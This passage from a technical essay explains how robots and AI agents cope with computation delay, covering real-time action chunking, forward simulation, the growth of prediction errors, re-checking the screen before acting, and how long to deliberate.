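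Real-time chunking makes the new chunk start with the actions that the robot is certain to execute while computing it. If computing takes four steps, the first four actions of the new chunk are copies of the next four in the old one. The model fills in the rest, much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a picture. It also keeps the actions after the copied ones close to the old chunk, but less closely the further ahead they are, so that the robot can still respond to its latest observation. To be cautious, the method uses the longest of several recent delays as its estimate of the next one.

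The neural network receives an old observation and the interim actions, and must produce a continuation that fits both. This is not strictly a forward simulation, because the method never computes where the robot will be.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. The simulated robots control forces rather than positions, so they cannot hold still while they compute. With delays of up to four steps, real-time chunking solved more of the tasks than the other methods, and its lead grew with the delay. They also ran 480 trials on a real two-armed robot across six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. When they added 100 or 200 ms to the computing delay, throughput (the share of a task completed per unit of time) did not fall with real-time chunking,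 but it fell steadily when the robot paused between chunks. Averaging old and new chunks made the robot shake so much that its safety stop switched it off.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, do simulate forward, but only for the robot's own body. Suppose the robot is in state s₁ when the model starts to compute, and will execute the actions a₁ and a₂ before the new chunk is ready. If each action is a change of position, the robot will then be at

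s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂

The model receives s₃ instead of s₁, along with the latest camera image. In our example, s₃ would give the cart's future position, 0.2 m, but the image would still show the ball at 0 m. This works best when the scene changes little during the computation, or when the model has learned to account for the change.

Existing models did not work well when simply given the robot's future position, because they relied mostly on the image and too little on the position. Tang and colleagues therefore trained them further on recorded movements, pairing each image with the robot's position and actions several steps later. The same image appeared with different positions and different correct actions, so the models had to use the position to get the actions right.

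In a simulated test much like that of Black and colleagues, with a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of trials, compared with 51.2% for a robot that switched chunks without any adjustment. The test somewhat favoured VLASH, because VLASH predicted the robot's future position by running the test simulator, although with different random noise. There was less to gain on a set of tasks where the scene changes slowly. The model π0.5 succeeded in 96.8% of these trials with no delay, and in 97.2%, 97.1% and 94.6% with VLASH and delays of one, two and three steps.

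In table tennis, a real robot using VLASH returned 11 of 20 serves from a human player. It returned none when it used pauses between chunks, simple switching or real-time chunking instead. The model ran about 15 times per second, so a ball at 3 m/s would have moved 20 cm during each computation. VLASH's advantage over real-time chunking came partly from speed, because real-time chunking has to fill in each chunk, which roughly doubled the computing time in Tang and colleagues' measurements.

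They also calculated each kind of robot's worst-case reaction time, which occurs when something changes just after the camera has taken a picture. Let L be the computing time and D the time to execute a chunk. A robot that pauses to compute must finish its current computation, execute the whole chunk and compute again, which takes D + 2L. A robot that computes continuously only has to finish its current computation and complete the next one, which takes 2L. With L = 23.2 ms and D = 500 ms, the first robot takes 546.4 ms and the second takes 46.4 ms. The second robot still acts on old information, but it starts new computations more often, so it commits to fixed actions for less time.

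Later work has tried to shorten or soften the commitment further. A2C2, which Tang and colleagues mention, adds parts to the network that correct the queued actions, much as the advanced-step controller corrects its plan, but this takes more computing time. *πR²* (2026) describes a version of real-time chunking that moves the extra work into training, so the robot doesn't have to do it while acting. It also discusses FASTER, a newer method that lets the robot react sooner and move more smoothly. FASTER still computes every action in a chunk from the same observation, so it can't respond to anything the cameras pick up while the robot is executing that chunk.

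### Several planners at once

The real-time agent of Ramstedt and Pal has to account for only one interim action, but it must finish each choice within one step, so a larger network needs a longer step and acts less often. Riemer and colleagues avoid this by running several copies of the network at staggered times. If one computation takes 0.5 s, five copies started 0.1 s apart produce an action every 0.1 s. If all five started together, they would also finish together, and four of their actions would be wasted.

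*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) separates latency, the time from an observation to the resulting action, from throughput, which here means how many decisions the agent can make per second. Overlapping planners improve only throughput, so the agent acts more often, but each action still depends on an observation that is 0.5 s old.

Riemer and colleagues divide the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with an ideal agent that acts optimally at every step, into three parts:

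total regret = learning + inaction + delay

The learning part is what the agent loses while it finds out how the world works, which it would lose even if the world waited for it. The inaction part comes from the steps at which no new action is ready and the default behaviour takes over. Let W be the length of one step of the world and I the time between the agent's actions. Over a period t, the number of such steps is

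(t / I) × (I − W) / W

With W = 0.1 s and a single planner that acts every 0.5 s, the agent controls only 20 of the 100 steps in 10 seconds, leaving 20 × 4 = 80 uncontrolled. With five planners, I equals W and the agent controls every step. The number of planners needed grows in proportion to the thinking time. At 60 frames per second, a planner that needs half a second to think would need 30 copies to act on every frame. In the experiments, each copy had its own processor.

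The delay part remains. Let p be the probability of the most likely next state, in the situation where the world is least predictable, and let n be the number of steps that pass during one computation. In the worst case, the loss per action is at least proportional to

1 − p^n

This is the chance that at least one of the n steps does not have its most likely outcome, if every step is as unpredictable as the worst one. For n = 5, it is about 0.05 when p is 0.99 and 0.41 when p is 0.9. Adding planners cannot reduce it, because n depends only on how long each planner takes. If the world is fully predictable, p is 1 and the loss is zero however long the agent thinks.

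Overlapping planners also make it harder to simulate forward. When a planner starts at 0.2 s, its action will take effect at 0.7 s, but the other four planners are still working out the actions for 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 s. Riemer and colleagues therefore cannot add the interim actions to the state the way Ramstedt and Pal did. A planner would have to predict what the others will choose, or do without that information. The agents in Riemer and colleagues' work learn by trial and error with the delay in place, so they can adjust to their own usual behaviour without computing it.

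The tests used video games that kept running while the agent computed and treated a missing action as no button press. In Tetris, agents with a single planner did no better than random play once their networks had a million parameters or more, because pieces landed before the agent had moved them. Overlapping planners kept much larger networks useful. In the Atari games, the remaining loss in performance depended on how predictable the game was. In Krull, the agents beat human scores even with long delays. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, they had great difficulty staying at a human level.

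## How prediction errors grow with thinking time

A rolling ball is much easier to predict than an opponent in Boxing, but it is still hard to predict exactly, and the forecast gets worse the longer the robot thinks. The forecast can be wrong because bumps in the table push the ball at random, because the world-model leaves out something such as friction, or because the camera mismeasured the ball's position or speed.

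These errors grow at different rates. Suppose bumps shift the ball by a random amount every 0.1 s, with a standard deviation (typical size) of 1 cm. Friction, which the world-model leaves out, slows the ball by 0.2 m/s every second, and the camera overestimates its speed by 2%.

| Source of error | After 0.5 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Random bumps | 2.2 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Friction missing from the world-model | 2.5 cm | 40 cm |
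| Speed measured 2% too high | 2 cm | 8 cm |

When the thinking time quadruples, the error from bumps doubles, because some bumps cancel others. The error from misjudging the starting speed quadruples. The error from friction grows sixteenfold, because friction makes the robot's speed estimate steadily worse. All three errors are about equal for a robot that thinks for half a second, but friction causes the largest error for one that thinks for two seconds, so that robot should improve its world-model first.

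No error in this example grows faster than the square of the thinking time. In a system that amplifies small differences, all three kinds of error can grow exponentially.

### Random disturbances

The linear system from the prediction formula shows how this happens. Add a random disturbance w[t] to it at every step, with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of all the others:

x[t+1] = A x[t] + B u[t−d] + w[t]

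The agent can't know the disturbances in advance, so it uses their mean, 0, and the prediction formula stays the same. After one step the forecast is wrong by w[t]. The next step multiplies this error by A and adds a new disturbance, which gives A w[t] + w[t+1]. After d steps the error is

w[t+d−1] + A w[t+d−2] + … + A^(d−1) w[t]

The variances of independent disturbances add up, and multiplying a disturbance by A^i multiplies its variance by A^(2i). The variance of the forecast error is therefore

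V(d) = Σ A^(2i), with i running from 0 to d−1

| | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.9 | 1 | 2.47 | 4.62 | 5.26 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | none |
| A = 1.1 | 1 | 3.67 | 27.3 | none |

With A = 1.1 and ten steps of thinking, the typical error is √27.3, or about 5.2 times the size of a single disturbance.

The limit for A = 0.9 is 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Without control, the system fluctuates around 0 with this same variance, so at the limit an agent predicts no better than one that has never observed the system. After ten steps, the error variance is 4.62, only 12% below the limit, so the observation is of little use by then.

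These errors also limit how well any controller can do. The controller with K = −1.1 brought the state to exactly 0 without disturbances, but with them the state has variance A² V(d) + 1, which equals V(d+1). For A = 1.1, this variance is 1 without delay, 5.45 with a delay of three steps and 34.0 with a delay of ten. No other controller can do better, because every controller has to choose each action before it can observe the last d + 1 disturbances. Mirkin notes that delays often severely limit control performance.

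Randomness lowers an agent's reward even more when mistakes are permanent. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. The agent earns a point each time it takes action 1 in state 1. In state 2, action 2 is correct but earns nothing. After a correct action, the agent is in state 1 with probability 1 − δ and in state 2 with probability δ. A wrong action can send it to state 3, where it stays forever and earns nothing.

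An agent that sees its current state never has to make a mistake. If δ is 1/2 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its expected total is 50.5 points. An agent that sees the state one step late has to guess from its second action on, and its expected total is 1.98 points. In general, the delayed agent gets this fraction of the other agent's total:

(1 − γ) / ((1 − γδ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

If δ is 0, the fraction is 1 and the delay causes no loss. Any loss therefore comes entirely from chance, since both agents know the rules perfectly and start from a known state.

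### A wrong world-model

Random disturbances partly cancel, but the errors of a wrong world-model may all point the same way. Suppose each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and the dynamics multiply the difference between any two states by at most L per step. An error e then becomes at most L e + ε after the next step. Starting from 0, the error after d steps is at most

ε (1 + L + … + L^(d−1)) = ε (1 − L^d) / (1 − L)

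*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* proves a version of this bound for beliefs, and multiplies it by how strongly future reward depends on the state to bound the lost reward. That loss is in addition to the reward an agent with a perfect world-model would lose because of the delay.

With ε = 0.1 and L = 1.1, the error is at most 0.33 after three steps and 1.59 after ten. With L = 0.9, it is at most 0.65 after ten steps and never exceeds 1. The bound grows exponentially only if L is greater than 1, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. The bound is a worst case, because L has to cover the most sensitive state the agent could reach.

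An agent can avoid feeding its own errors back into the world-model by predicting the present state directly. The paper uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained to predict all the missing states at once from the last observed state and the actions and rewards since then. A mistake in one predicted state therefore does not become an input to the next.

The bound for the direct method is proportional to a single error, ε_direct, and does not contain the delay. But the paper defines ε_direct as the largest error at any point in the forecast, so it may be larger for longer delays. The proof shows only that the direct method has the better guarantee if ε_direct is smaller than the accumulated error of the step-by-step method. Neither method can predict random disturbances.

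### Chaos and the limit on useful thinking time

A forecast can fail even when the world is deterministic and the agent's model of it is perfect, because a small measurement error can grow. For example, suppose the world's state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and loses its whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, the sequence goes 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. If an agent measures the starting value as 0.301, its prediction for step five is 0.632 and the true value is 0.6, which may be good enough. For step eight, it predicts 0.056, but the true value is 0.8.

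This system is chaotic, meaning that its state stays within a fixed range while small differences grow exponentially until they are about as large as the range. A ball that bounces among round posts behaves similarly, because a small difference in where it hits one post becomes a larger difference in its direction. In a chaotic system, a small starting error δ₀ grows to about

δ₀ e^(λT)

after a time T. The constant λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and in the doubling example it is ln 2 per step. If the agent can tolerate an error of at most D, its forecast is useful for a time of about

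(1/λ) ln(D/δ₀)

With D = 0.1 and δ₀ = 0.001, the forecast in the doubling example lasts 6.6 steps. A sensor a thousand times more precise extends this only to 16.6 steps, because each doubling of precision adds one step. Even perfect measurement would not remove the limit in practice, because any small disturbance or modelling error creates a new difference that grows in the same way.

If an agent thinks for longer than this, a plan that depends on the exact state is useless, however good it would have been at the start. A faster computer helps if it shortens the thinking time, but doing more computation doesn't, because the measurement lacks the information the agent needs. Plans that depend only on how the system usually behaves, such as buying a coat for next January, are not affected.

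### One predicted state or the whole belief

Even an agent that knows how uncertain its forecast is can act badly if it plans only for the average outcome. Suppose a robot cart is driving towards a person who will step 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right before it arrives, with equal probability. As with the ball that bounces off a post, the average position is in the middle, where the person will never be. If the robot plans for that position, it will avoid the middle and pass on one side, where it has a 50% chance of hitting the person. If it plans with its whole belief, which includes both possible positions, it will drive straight through the middle, which is certain to be free.

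The most likely position can mislead too. If the person steps left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, a robot that plans only for the step left treats the middle and the right as equally safe. If it chooses the right, it has a 40% chance of a collision.

Whether the average is a good guide depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the robot has to place its gripper at a position a to meet a ball at an uncertain position x, and the cost is the squared distance between them. If x has mean m and variance v, the expected cost is

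(a − m)² + v

The robot's choice affects only the first term, so a = m is best for a belief of any shape. If the ball is equally likely to be at −1 m or +1 m, a gripper at 0 has an expected squared error of 1 m², while a gripper at either end has one of 2 m². But if the only goal is to catch the ball, and the gripper must be within 10 cm to catch it, a gripper at 0 never succeeds and one at either end succeeds half the time.

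With a quadratic penalty, the average is also enough for choosing a whole sequence of actions in a linear system, because V(d) does not depend on the actions. This is why Kleinman's controller can plan from a single estimate. An agent generally needs the whole belief when the penalty jumps at some point, as in a collision, or when an error in one direction is worse than in the other. It also needs the whole belief when its actions affect its uncertainty. For example, a cart that slows down near the person travels a shorter distance while relying on old information.

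Most systems have no formula for the belief, but the agent can approximate it with many simulations. It picks, say, a thousand possible starting states in proportion to their probabilities and runs each one forward with its own random disturbances. It then chooses the action with the best average result. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* describes this technique, called particle filtering, as a way to represent the belief when the agent has learned its world-model from experience. If the agent can't run the simulations in parallel, a thousand of them take a thousand times as long as one, which adds to the thinking time that made the forecast uncertain.

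### Experiments on learning under delay

*Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) sorts methods for learning under delay into those that give the agent the augmented state, those that predict the present state, and those that deal with random delays or partly hidden states. Experiments comparing augmentation with prediction give some idea of how much prediction errors matter in practice.

Karamzade and colleagues recount that Walsh and colleagues predicted the unobserved state in 2009 with a deterministic world-model. In 2021, Derman, Dalal and Mannor introduced a method that predicts that state one step at a time with an approximate world-model. Karamzade and colleagues adapted Dreamer, a system that learns a world-model and trains its policy inside it. One version simulates forward to the present and acts on the result. Another trains the policy to act directly on the last known state and the pending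 actions.

Karamzade and colleagues tested both versions on simulated bodies in tasks such as walking, swimming and balancing, with delays of 2 to 20 steps. On a walking task, the two scored about the same at a delay of 2, with 874 for the simulating version and 878 for the version given pending actions. At a delay of 20, the simulating version scored 173 and the other 382. They attribute the simulating version's drop to one-step errors that accumulate in the simulation. But the pattern depends on the task. On a swimming task, the simulating version scored 298 at a delay of 2 and 316 at a delay of 20. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum with a delay of 20, it beat the other version by 144 to 79.

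Lee and colleagues used the method of Derman, Dalal and Mannor as one of the baselines for their own method, D²HPG. Once the delayed observations have arrived, they match each recorded action with the actual state of the world when the agent took it. They use these data to train a policy for a world without delay. They then train a second policy, which sees only the augmented state, to choose the actions the first would choose without computing a predicted state.

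The table shows returns averaged over a million training steps and five runs. Without delay, the same basic learning algorithm scored 964 at balancing a pole on a cart and 8,608 at running with a two-legged body called HalfCheetah.

| Method | Pole, delay 5 | Pole, delay 10 | Pole, delay 20 | HalfCheetah, delay 5 | HalfCheetah, delay 10 | HalfCheetah, delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the delay | 32 | 21 | 24 | −276 | −281 | −262 |
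| Predict step by step | 926 | 714 | 68 | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| Learn from the augmented state | 936 | 932 | 341 | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| D²HPG | 950 | 937 | 637 | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

A pole that starts to fall keeps falling faster, so it resembles the linear system with A = 1.1. Step-by-step prediction works almost perfectly for the pole at a delay of 5 but fails at 20, as expected if errors grow exponentially. Lee and colleagues also suspect that accumulated prediction errors cause the failure. However, the returns are averaged over all of training, so a low return could come from slow learning as well as from poor prediction.

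The simulator has no randomness of its own, so a perfect world-model would have predicted every state exactly. To test the effect of randomness, Lee and colleagues added random noise to every action at a delay of 10. On five tasks, D²HPG kept between 90% and 100% of its return when the noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the largest possible action, and between 65% and 84% at 10%. They did not report the same test without delay, so it is unclear how much of the loss the delay caused.

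The direct predictor from *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays*, trained on recorded movements, handled much longer delays. The paper scores agents on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the return of an ordinary agent without delay. With a delay of 128 steps, agents using the direct predictor scored 0.41, 0.20 and 0.40 on HalfCheetah, a hopping task and a walking task. The better of two step-by-step methods scored 0.15, 0.09 and 0.08.

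Accumulated errors can't fully explain this gap, because the same two methods scored at most 0.13 on HalfCheetah and the walking task even at a delay of 8. At that delay, methods that use the augmented state had the best scores on all three tasks. Prediction had an advantage only when the list of pending actions became very long.

The recorded movements also limited the direct predictor. With a delay of 32, further training on the agent's own experience raised its score from 0.64 to 0.96 on the walking task and from 0.68 to 0.84 on the hopping task, although the scores varied a lot between runs. The score on HalfCheetah did not improve. Some of a learned world-model's error therefore seems to come from situations that were rare in its training data.

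### Looking again

No amount of training would let an agent predict that a dialog box is about to cover the button it wants to click, but the agent can look at the screen again before it clicks.

AI agents that operate a computer usually take a screenshot, reason about it, act, wait for a fixed time and start again. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) cites an average gap of 6.5 s between screenshot and action on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The paper calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when it takes effect.

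Their system, NightWatch, adds a second, much smaller model that watches the screen while the main agent works. It looks at the screen up to ten times a second and, when something has changed, answers fixed questions such as whether a new dialog box has appeared. Simple rules turn its answers into three kinds of intervention:

- *Interrupt*: if a new dialog box, error or page appears while the agent is reasoning, the agent stops and starts again from the current screen.
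- *Void*: if the target of the action has moved, changed or disappeared just before the agent acts, the system cancels the action.
- *Wake*: after an action, the agent takes its next screenshot as soon as the screen has settled, instead of after a fixed wait.

In a whack-a-mole game, for example, the agent saw a mole in the centre hole 4.9 s into the game and decided to click there. By the time the click was ready at 9.7 s, the mole had moved. NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent hit the mole in its new hole. With NightWatch, the agent solved this task in all three runs, while the unmodified agent failed in all three.

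Su and colleagues tested NightWatch on 100 OSWorld tasks, running each three times. With the larger of their two agents, the screen had changed significantly before the action on 8.3% of steps, down from 17.4%. Time spent on anything other than reasoning fell by 33%, but total time fell by only 8% because reasoning takes up most of it. The success rate hardly changed, at 68.0% compared with 66.3%. Little of the improvement came from catching stale actions, since NightWatch interrupted the agent about once every two tasks and cancelled an action about once every 33. Most of the time saved came from shorter waits.

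On 49 web tasks where the page keeps changing, NightWatch intervened more often and raised success from 39.5% to 44.2% with the larger agent, but success stayed at 34.7% with the smaller one. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary fixed-wait agent inside their own controller, it scored 33.3% instead of 39.5%, so the 4.7-point gain is smaller than the difference between two versions of the baseline. Removing parts of the system had a clearer effect. Success fell to 30.6% without interrupts. Without the ability to cancel actions, it fell to 36.1%, and the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

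The check also has to identify which changes matter. A rival method that compares pixels before each click scored 33.3% on the web tasks, below the unmodified agent. It did badly on live dashboards, where it could not distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong.

Looking again works only if the world stays still long enough for the agent to finish a plan. Suppose the agent needs a time T to think, and relevant changes happen at random, on average once every m seconds. An attempt then succeeds with probability e^(−T/m), so an agent that checks only at the end needs T e^(T/m) seconds on average. If it restarts as soon as something changes, it wastes less time on failed attempts and needs m (e^(T/m) − 1) seconds. For T = 5 s, this gives

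| Average time between changes | Restart at once | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 5.2 s | 5.4 s |
| 5 s | 8.6 s | 13.6 s |
| 1 s | 147 s | 742 s |

The web tests showed the same limit. On 21 of the 49 tasks, both the unmodified agent and NightWatch failed in every run. The agent spent 9.1 s reasoning per step on these tasks, and the screen often changed faster than that. Su and colleagues conclude that such screens need a faster agent.

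Looking again is therefore better than simulating when relevant changes are rare and unpredictable and the agent can safely start over. This is an inference from how the two methods work, since Su and colleagues did not test NightWatch against an agent that simulates forward. Starting over is not always safe. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* gives the example of a self-driving car whose fastest sensor detects a sudden obstacle. The car cannot wait for its other sensors, and even braking may be the wrong response.

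Simulating forward works better than starting over after every change when the world changes constantly but predictably. The rolling ball is never where the robot last saw it, so a robot that kept starting over would never move its arm. The robot can combine the two methods by simulating the ball to 1 m, planning for that position, and taking a quick picture just before moving its arm. If the ball is where the simulation predicted, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise it corrects the plan, as the advanced-step controller does, or makes a new one. In the linear system with A = 1.1, an agent that has been thinking for ten steps can reduce its error variance from 27.3 to 1 by taking a measurement one step before it acts, provided it can correct its plan within that step.

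## How long to think, and whether the simulation can catch up

So far we have assumed a thinking time, such as half a second for the robot arm. But forward simulation also takes time, and the ball keeps rolling while the simulation runs. The robot therefore has to simulate far enough ahead to cover that time too.

Let p be the planning time, which the agent needs to choose an action once it has a simulated state to plan from. Let r be the speed ratio, the seconds of world time that the agent simulates per second of real time. Simulating T seconds takes T/r seconds, so the thinking time is

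T = p + T/r

Solving for T gives

T = p r / (r − 1)

Suppose the robot needs 0.9 s to plan. If its simulator runs ten times faster than the world, T is 1 s. The robot spends 0.1 s simulating one second of rolling, and the remaining 0.9 s planning. If the simulator is only 25% faster than the world, T is 4.5 s, and the robot spends 3.6 s of that simulating.

| Speed ratio r | Thinking time T for p = 0.9 s |
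|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 s |
| 10 | 1 s |
| 2 | 1.8 s |
| 1.25 | 4.5 s |
| 1.1 | 9.9 s |
| 1 or less | never catches up |

Suppose the robot simulates in rounds. It first simulates the 0.9 s it will need for planning. At r = 10 this takes 0.09 s, so it has to simulate another 0.09 s, which takes 0.009 s, and so on. The total time it must simulate is p (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + …), which is finite only if r is greater than 1. At r = 1, each round leaves as much time to simulate as the round before, and below 1 it leaves more.

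A slow simulator delays the robot even more if the planner also uses it to test candidate plans. Suppose the robot compares nine plans by simulating each for one second, one after the other. At r = 10 this takes 0.9 s, so T is 1 s as before. At r = 1.25, planning takes 7.2 s and T rises to 36 s. Simulating many possible starting states also increases T. Running five simulations on a single processor divides the speed ratio by five, so a robot with r = 10 and p = 0.9 s would need 1.8 s instead of 1 s, and with ten simulations it would never catch up.

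### Leaving out detail

The agent can raise r by simulating in less detail. The robot can ignore the air in the room and the far end of the table, or compute the ball's position every 0.1 s instead of every millisecond. This makes each simulated second less accurate, but the agent has fewer seconds to simulate.

Suppose a detailed model of the ball runs at r = 1.25, and its forecast drifts by 1 cm per simulated second. A rough model runs at r = 10 and drifts by 3 cm per simulated second. With p = 0.9 s, the detailed model has to cover 4.5 s and ends up 4.5 cm off. The rough model covers 1 s and ends up 3 cm off, so it is the better choice. Its advantage is larger if errors grow with the square of time, as they did when the world-model left out friction. A detailed model that is 1 cm off after one second would then be about 20 cm off after 4.5 s.

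Simplifying further soon brings little benefit, because T can never be shorter than p. Going from r = 10 to r = 100 shortens T only from 1 s to 0.91 s. With constant drift, this extra simplification is worthwhile only if it makes the drift less than 10% faster.

### Fixing the moment of action first

To use the formula, the agent has to know the planning time p in advance, but p often depends on the state it plans from. The robot can plan a grasp quickly if the ball is on an otherwise empty table, but much more slowly if the ball has rolled in among some cups. So the robot can't work out either p or the starting state without already knowing the other.

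The usual solution is to fix the moment of action first. The robot decides to act T = 1 s after the observation, simulates up to that moment, and plans in the remaining T (1 − 1/r). At r = 10 it has 0.9 s for planning, and at r = 1.25 only 0.2 s. This works only if the planner has a usable answer when the time is up.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the name "anytime algorithm" for such a planner. It returns an answer whenever the agent stops it, and its answers improve predictably with time. The agent can also pause it and resume it later with almost no overhead. A chess program that searches one move ahead, then two, then three is an example, because it can always play the best move from its last completed search.

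Their example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A performance profile gives the value of the answer for each amount of thinking time.

When several objects are on the belt, the robot also has to divide its thinking time among them. Dean and Boddy's algorithm works backwards from the last deadline. Suppose object A reaches the end in 1 s and object B in 3 s, and t seconds of thought about either are worth 1 − e^(−t). After the first second the robot can only think about B, so B gets those two seconds. The algorithm then gives each small slice of the first second to whichever object gains more from it, which is always A because B already has two seconds. The total value is 1.50, compared with 1.31 for splitting the first second equally. For profiles with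 diminishing returns like these, short enough slices bring the result as close to the optimum as desired.

Dean and Boddy assume that predicting an event takes a fixed amount of time, which they subtract from the time available. This avoids the catch-up condition, in which prediction time grows with T. They do briefly consider stale observations, imagining a robot that chooses when to collect its sensor data, can collect it only once, and has to extrapolate from it. If the robot collects the data early, it has more time to think, but its extrapolation is less accurate. They suggest treating the value of the answer as a function of thinking time and the age of the data, and adapting their algorithm to that function.

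### The best thinking time

If no deadline dictates the moment of action, the agent has to choose one. Suppose a plan made in time T has quality 1 − e^(−T/s), where s measures how slowly the planner improves, and each second of delay costs k. The net value is

1 − e^(−T/s) − kT

The agent should stop when another moment of thought improves the plan by exactly as much as it costs. The plan improves at the rate (1/s) e^(−T/s), and setting this equal to k gives

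T = s ln(1/(ks))

With s = 1 s and k = 0.1, the best thinking time is 2.3 s. With k = 0.5, it is 0.69 s, and an agent that thinks for more than 1.6 s does worse than one that doesn't think at all. If k is 1/s or more, even the first moment of thought does at least as much harm as good, so the agent should act at once.

These times assume that the simulation is instantaneous. Otherwise the agent has only T (1 − 1/r) for planning, and s r/(r−1) replaces s in the formula. For s = 1 s this gives

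| Cost of delay k | Best T with instant simulation | Best T with r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 s | 3.22 s |
| 0.3 | 1.20 s | 1.02 s |
| 0.5 | 0.69 s | 0 s |
| 1 | 0 s | 0 s |

An agent with a slow simulator should think longer when delay does little harm, because it has to make up for the time it spends simulating. It should stop thinking sooner when delay does a lot of harm.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* draws a similar curve, in which the agent does best if it stops thinking after about 2.5 time units. If it thinks for more than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess. The textbook also notes that the loss from delay rarely grows in a straight line, and that plans usually improve in jumps.

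The advice to act at once assumes that the loss from delay grows linearly. If delay instead does no harm by itself, but an unforeseen event that ruins the plan occurs on average once every m seconds, the expected value after thinking for time T is (1 − e^(−T/s)) e^(−T/m). The best thinking time is then s ln(1 + m/s). For s = 1 s, this is 2.4 s when m is 10 s and 0.69 s when m is 1 s. It is always above zero, because an agent that hasn't thought has no plan and so an expected value of zero.

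### Deciding how long to decide

Both formulas need numbers that the agent rarely knows. It could estimate s and k, but it would have to decide how long to spend on the estimate. That decision also takes time, so the same problem comes up again at every level.

In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I is perfect rationality, which ignores the resources thinking uses. Type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, illustrate type II with a chess program that has a time limit for each move. A type II program would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move within the limit, but working out which positions to examine may take an extreme amount of computation.

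They also describe a "calculatively rational" agent, which ignores the problem and eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started to think. The robot that plans a perfect grasp for a ball at 0 m is such an agent.

The catch-up condition also involved an endless series, but the total time was finite because each round took only 1/r as long as the one before. When an agent deliberates about its own deliberation, the rounds need not shrink this way, so the total may not be finite. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original decision.

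Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald simplified the question by asking it about one small computation at a time. Following their work, *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and continues optimally, minus a penalty for computing. The agent stops and acts when no computation has a positive value.

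Suppose a robot can take route A, which is worth 5 points, or route B, which is worth 2 or 6 with equal probability. Without further thought it takes A, because B is worth only 4 on average. A computation that reveals the value of B has a 50% chance of making the robot switch and gain 1 point, so it is worth 0.5 points, ignoring the time it takes. If B were worth 3 or 5 instead, the computation would be worth nothing, because the robot could never gain by switching.

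Computing this value exactly is intractable in general, since the agent would also have to plan all its later computations. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, therefore valued each computation as if it were the last. This can make an agent stop too early. Suppose route B has two halves, each worth 1 or 3 points with equal probability, and the robot loses 0.05 points for each half it checks. Checking one half raises the estimate for B to at most 5, which is no better than A, so the robot takes A without checking. But there is a 25% chance that both halves are worth 3 and B is worth 6. Checking the first half, and then the second if the first is worth 3, would gain an average of 0.25 points and lose an average of 0.075 to the checks.

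Russell and Wefald showed that their assumption does not hold in general, but their program for the board game Othello still soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining far fewer of them.

In practice, the regress stops at a rule that the agent follows without working out whether it is the best one. The simplest such rule is a fixed time limit. Russell and Wefald computed parts of the higher-level reasoning in advance, so their program needed only a quick estimate during the game. Dean and Boddy ignored the time their algorithm takes to divide up thinking time, because the algorithm is simple and the robot usually has few events to consider. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect reasoning about what to compute is often worse than none, because an agent without it finds the same solution with less computation.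 But a limited amount can be better than either.

For a single decision, none of these rules has a principled justification, because the agent could not show that it is stopping at the best moment without doing the calculation the rule is meant to avoid. Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think that the usual approximations are optimal in any sense. But a designer who has time to compare how the rules perform over many decisions can have a good reason to choose one. The designer is then choosing a program for the agent's whole life, which is how Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress.

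### Planning while options expire

Delay often does no harm until an option disappears. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) describes problems in which every action has a latest start time, and a plan must be complete before its first action can begin. Each unfinished plan therefore has a deadline, which may be uncertain because the planner hasn't yet chosen all of the plan's actions.

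Suppose a traveller can take a train or a taxi. The train plan needs another eight minutes of work, and the taxi plan needs four or eight with equal probability. The paper points out that dividing the time equally is certain to fail. For example, suppose the train plan has to be ready within nine minutes and the taxi plan within seven. The taxi plan will have received only 3.5 minutes of work by its deadline and the train plan only 4.5, so neither will be ready. Working only on the taxi plan succeeds half the time, and working only on the train plan always succeeds.

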